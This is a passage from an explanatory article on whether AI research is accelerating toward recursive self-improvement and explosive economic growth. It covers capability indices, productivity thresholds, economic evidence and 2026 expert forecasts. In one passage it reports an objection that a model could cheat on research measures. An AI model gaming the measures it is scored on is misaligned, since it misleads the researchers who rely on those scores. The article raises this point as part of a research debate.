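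AI progress has also sped up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of Epoch AI's four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Human researchers developed that method, much as Kurzweil would expect when a new paradigm replaces an old one.

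A company that doubles its pace once may simply continue at the new pace rather than enter an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculated how much each further improvement in AI must raise researchers' output to keep the loop going without more people or chips. On their figures, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index by about 4.5 points, and the next doubling takes twice as much research. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore at least double what researchers produce, which works out at about 15 per cent a point.

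Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. To meet the threshold, research productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points. Even the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported falls short, at 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger. Their calculation averages over the whole period, so it could miss a recent rise above the threshold. It also depends on the estimate that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency rose sixfold instead, the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent a point, the same as the reported productivity gain.

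### Explosive economic growth

Even explosive progress in software might not speed up progress in much of the economy. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, which computers can test quickly, without getting much better at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The delays outside research would also apply to whatever AI did invent.

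The case for explosive growth in the whole economy assumes AI that can do most kinds of work. An economy could then build workers as it builds machines. Twice as many machines and AI workers would produce roughly twice as much, which would pay for more of both, while AI systems doing research would improve the technology. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, examines about a dozen arguments for and against. It defines explosive growth as about ten times the usual rate in rich economies, or 20 to 30 per cent a year, and puts the chance of it by 2100 at about even.

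In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu find many of the objections too vague. Critics say that physical limits or scarce resources would soon stop growth, but they rarely calculate how much growth could happen first. The known limits on energy and computing support this complaint, since they leave room for a long period of rapid growth. But forecasts of explosive growth apply economic models to conditions in which nobody has tested them, and Erdil and Besiroglu give this as a reason not to be confident in their own estimate.

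In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such growth. If computers were about to replace ordinary labour, productivity should, for example, be accelerating and the owners of capital should be receiving a growing share of income. Kendiukhov reports that the tests tended to show that the singularity was not near. Later evidence suggests the same. American productivity growth slowed after 2003. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

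These are good reasons to doubt that explosive economic growth has begun. They are less useful for predicting whether it will, because a feedback loop inside a few AI companies would hardly show up in national statistics until its products had spread.

### Forecasts in 2026

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but he changed his mind that autumn. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI software would improve itself explosively within three years without more computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI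 Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50 per cent.

An earlier pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), asked directly about a threefold acceleration in the growth of "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. In August 2025 the median expert put the chance of this by 2029 at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of past predictions, put it at 8 per cent. METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic measures test scores at one company, so it does not show how close the world has come to a threefold acceleration.

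Patel bases his case on a comparison with mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems but has not yet shown that it can ask deep questions or start new fields. He argues that this weakness matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little about theory. A model that keeps combining known ideas could find many such methods. His example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier from ideas already available.

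Critics doubt that AI research is as easy to check as a proof. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot cheat on. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

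Kaplan's essay shows a weakness in the first of these. A model's error in predicting text, called its loss, helps forecast how strong the model will be after the first stage of training. But it doesn't measure what models learn in the later stage, when they are trained to solve scientific problems and write code. An AI that optimised loss alone could miss much of what makes a model useful for research.

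Data could also hold the loop back if models can learn new skills only from material that human experts prepare. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs. Patel does not consider this an obstacle, because most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. His argument is reasonable for predicting text but less convincing for medicine or engineering, where someone may have to run a slow experiment to get the data.
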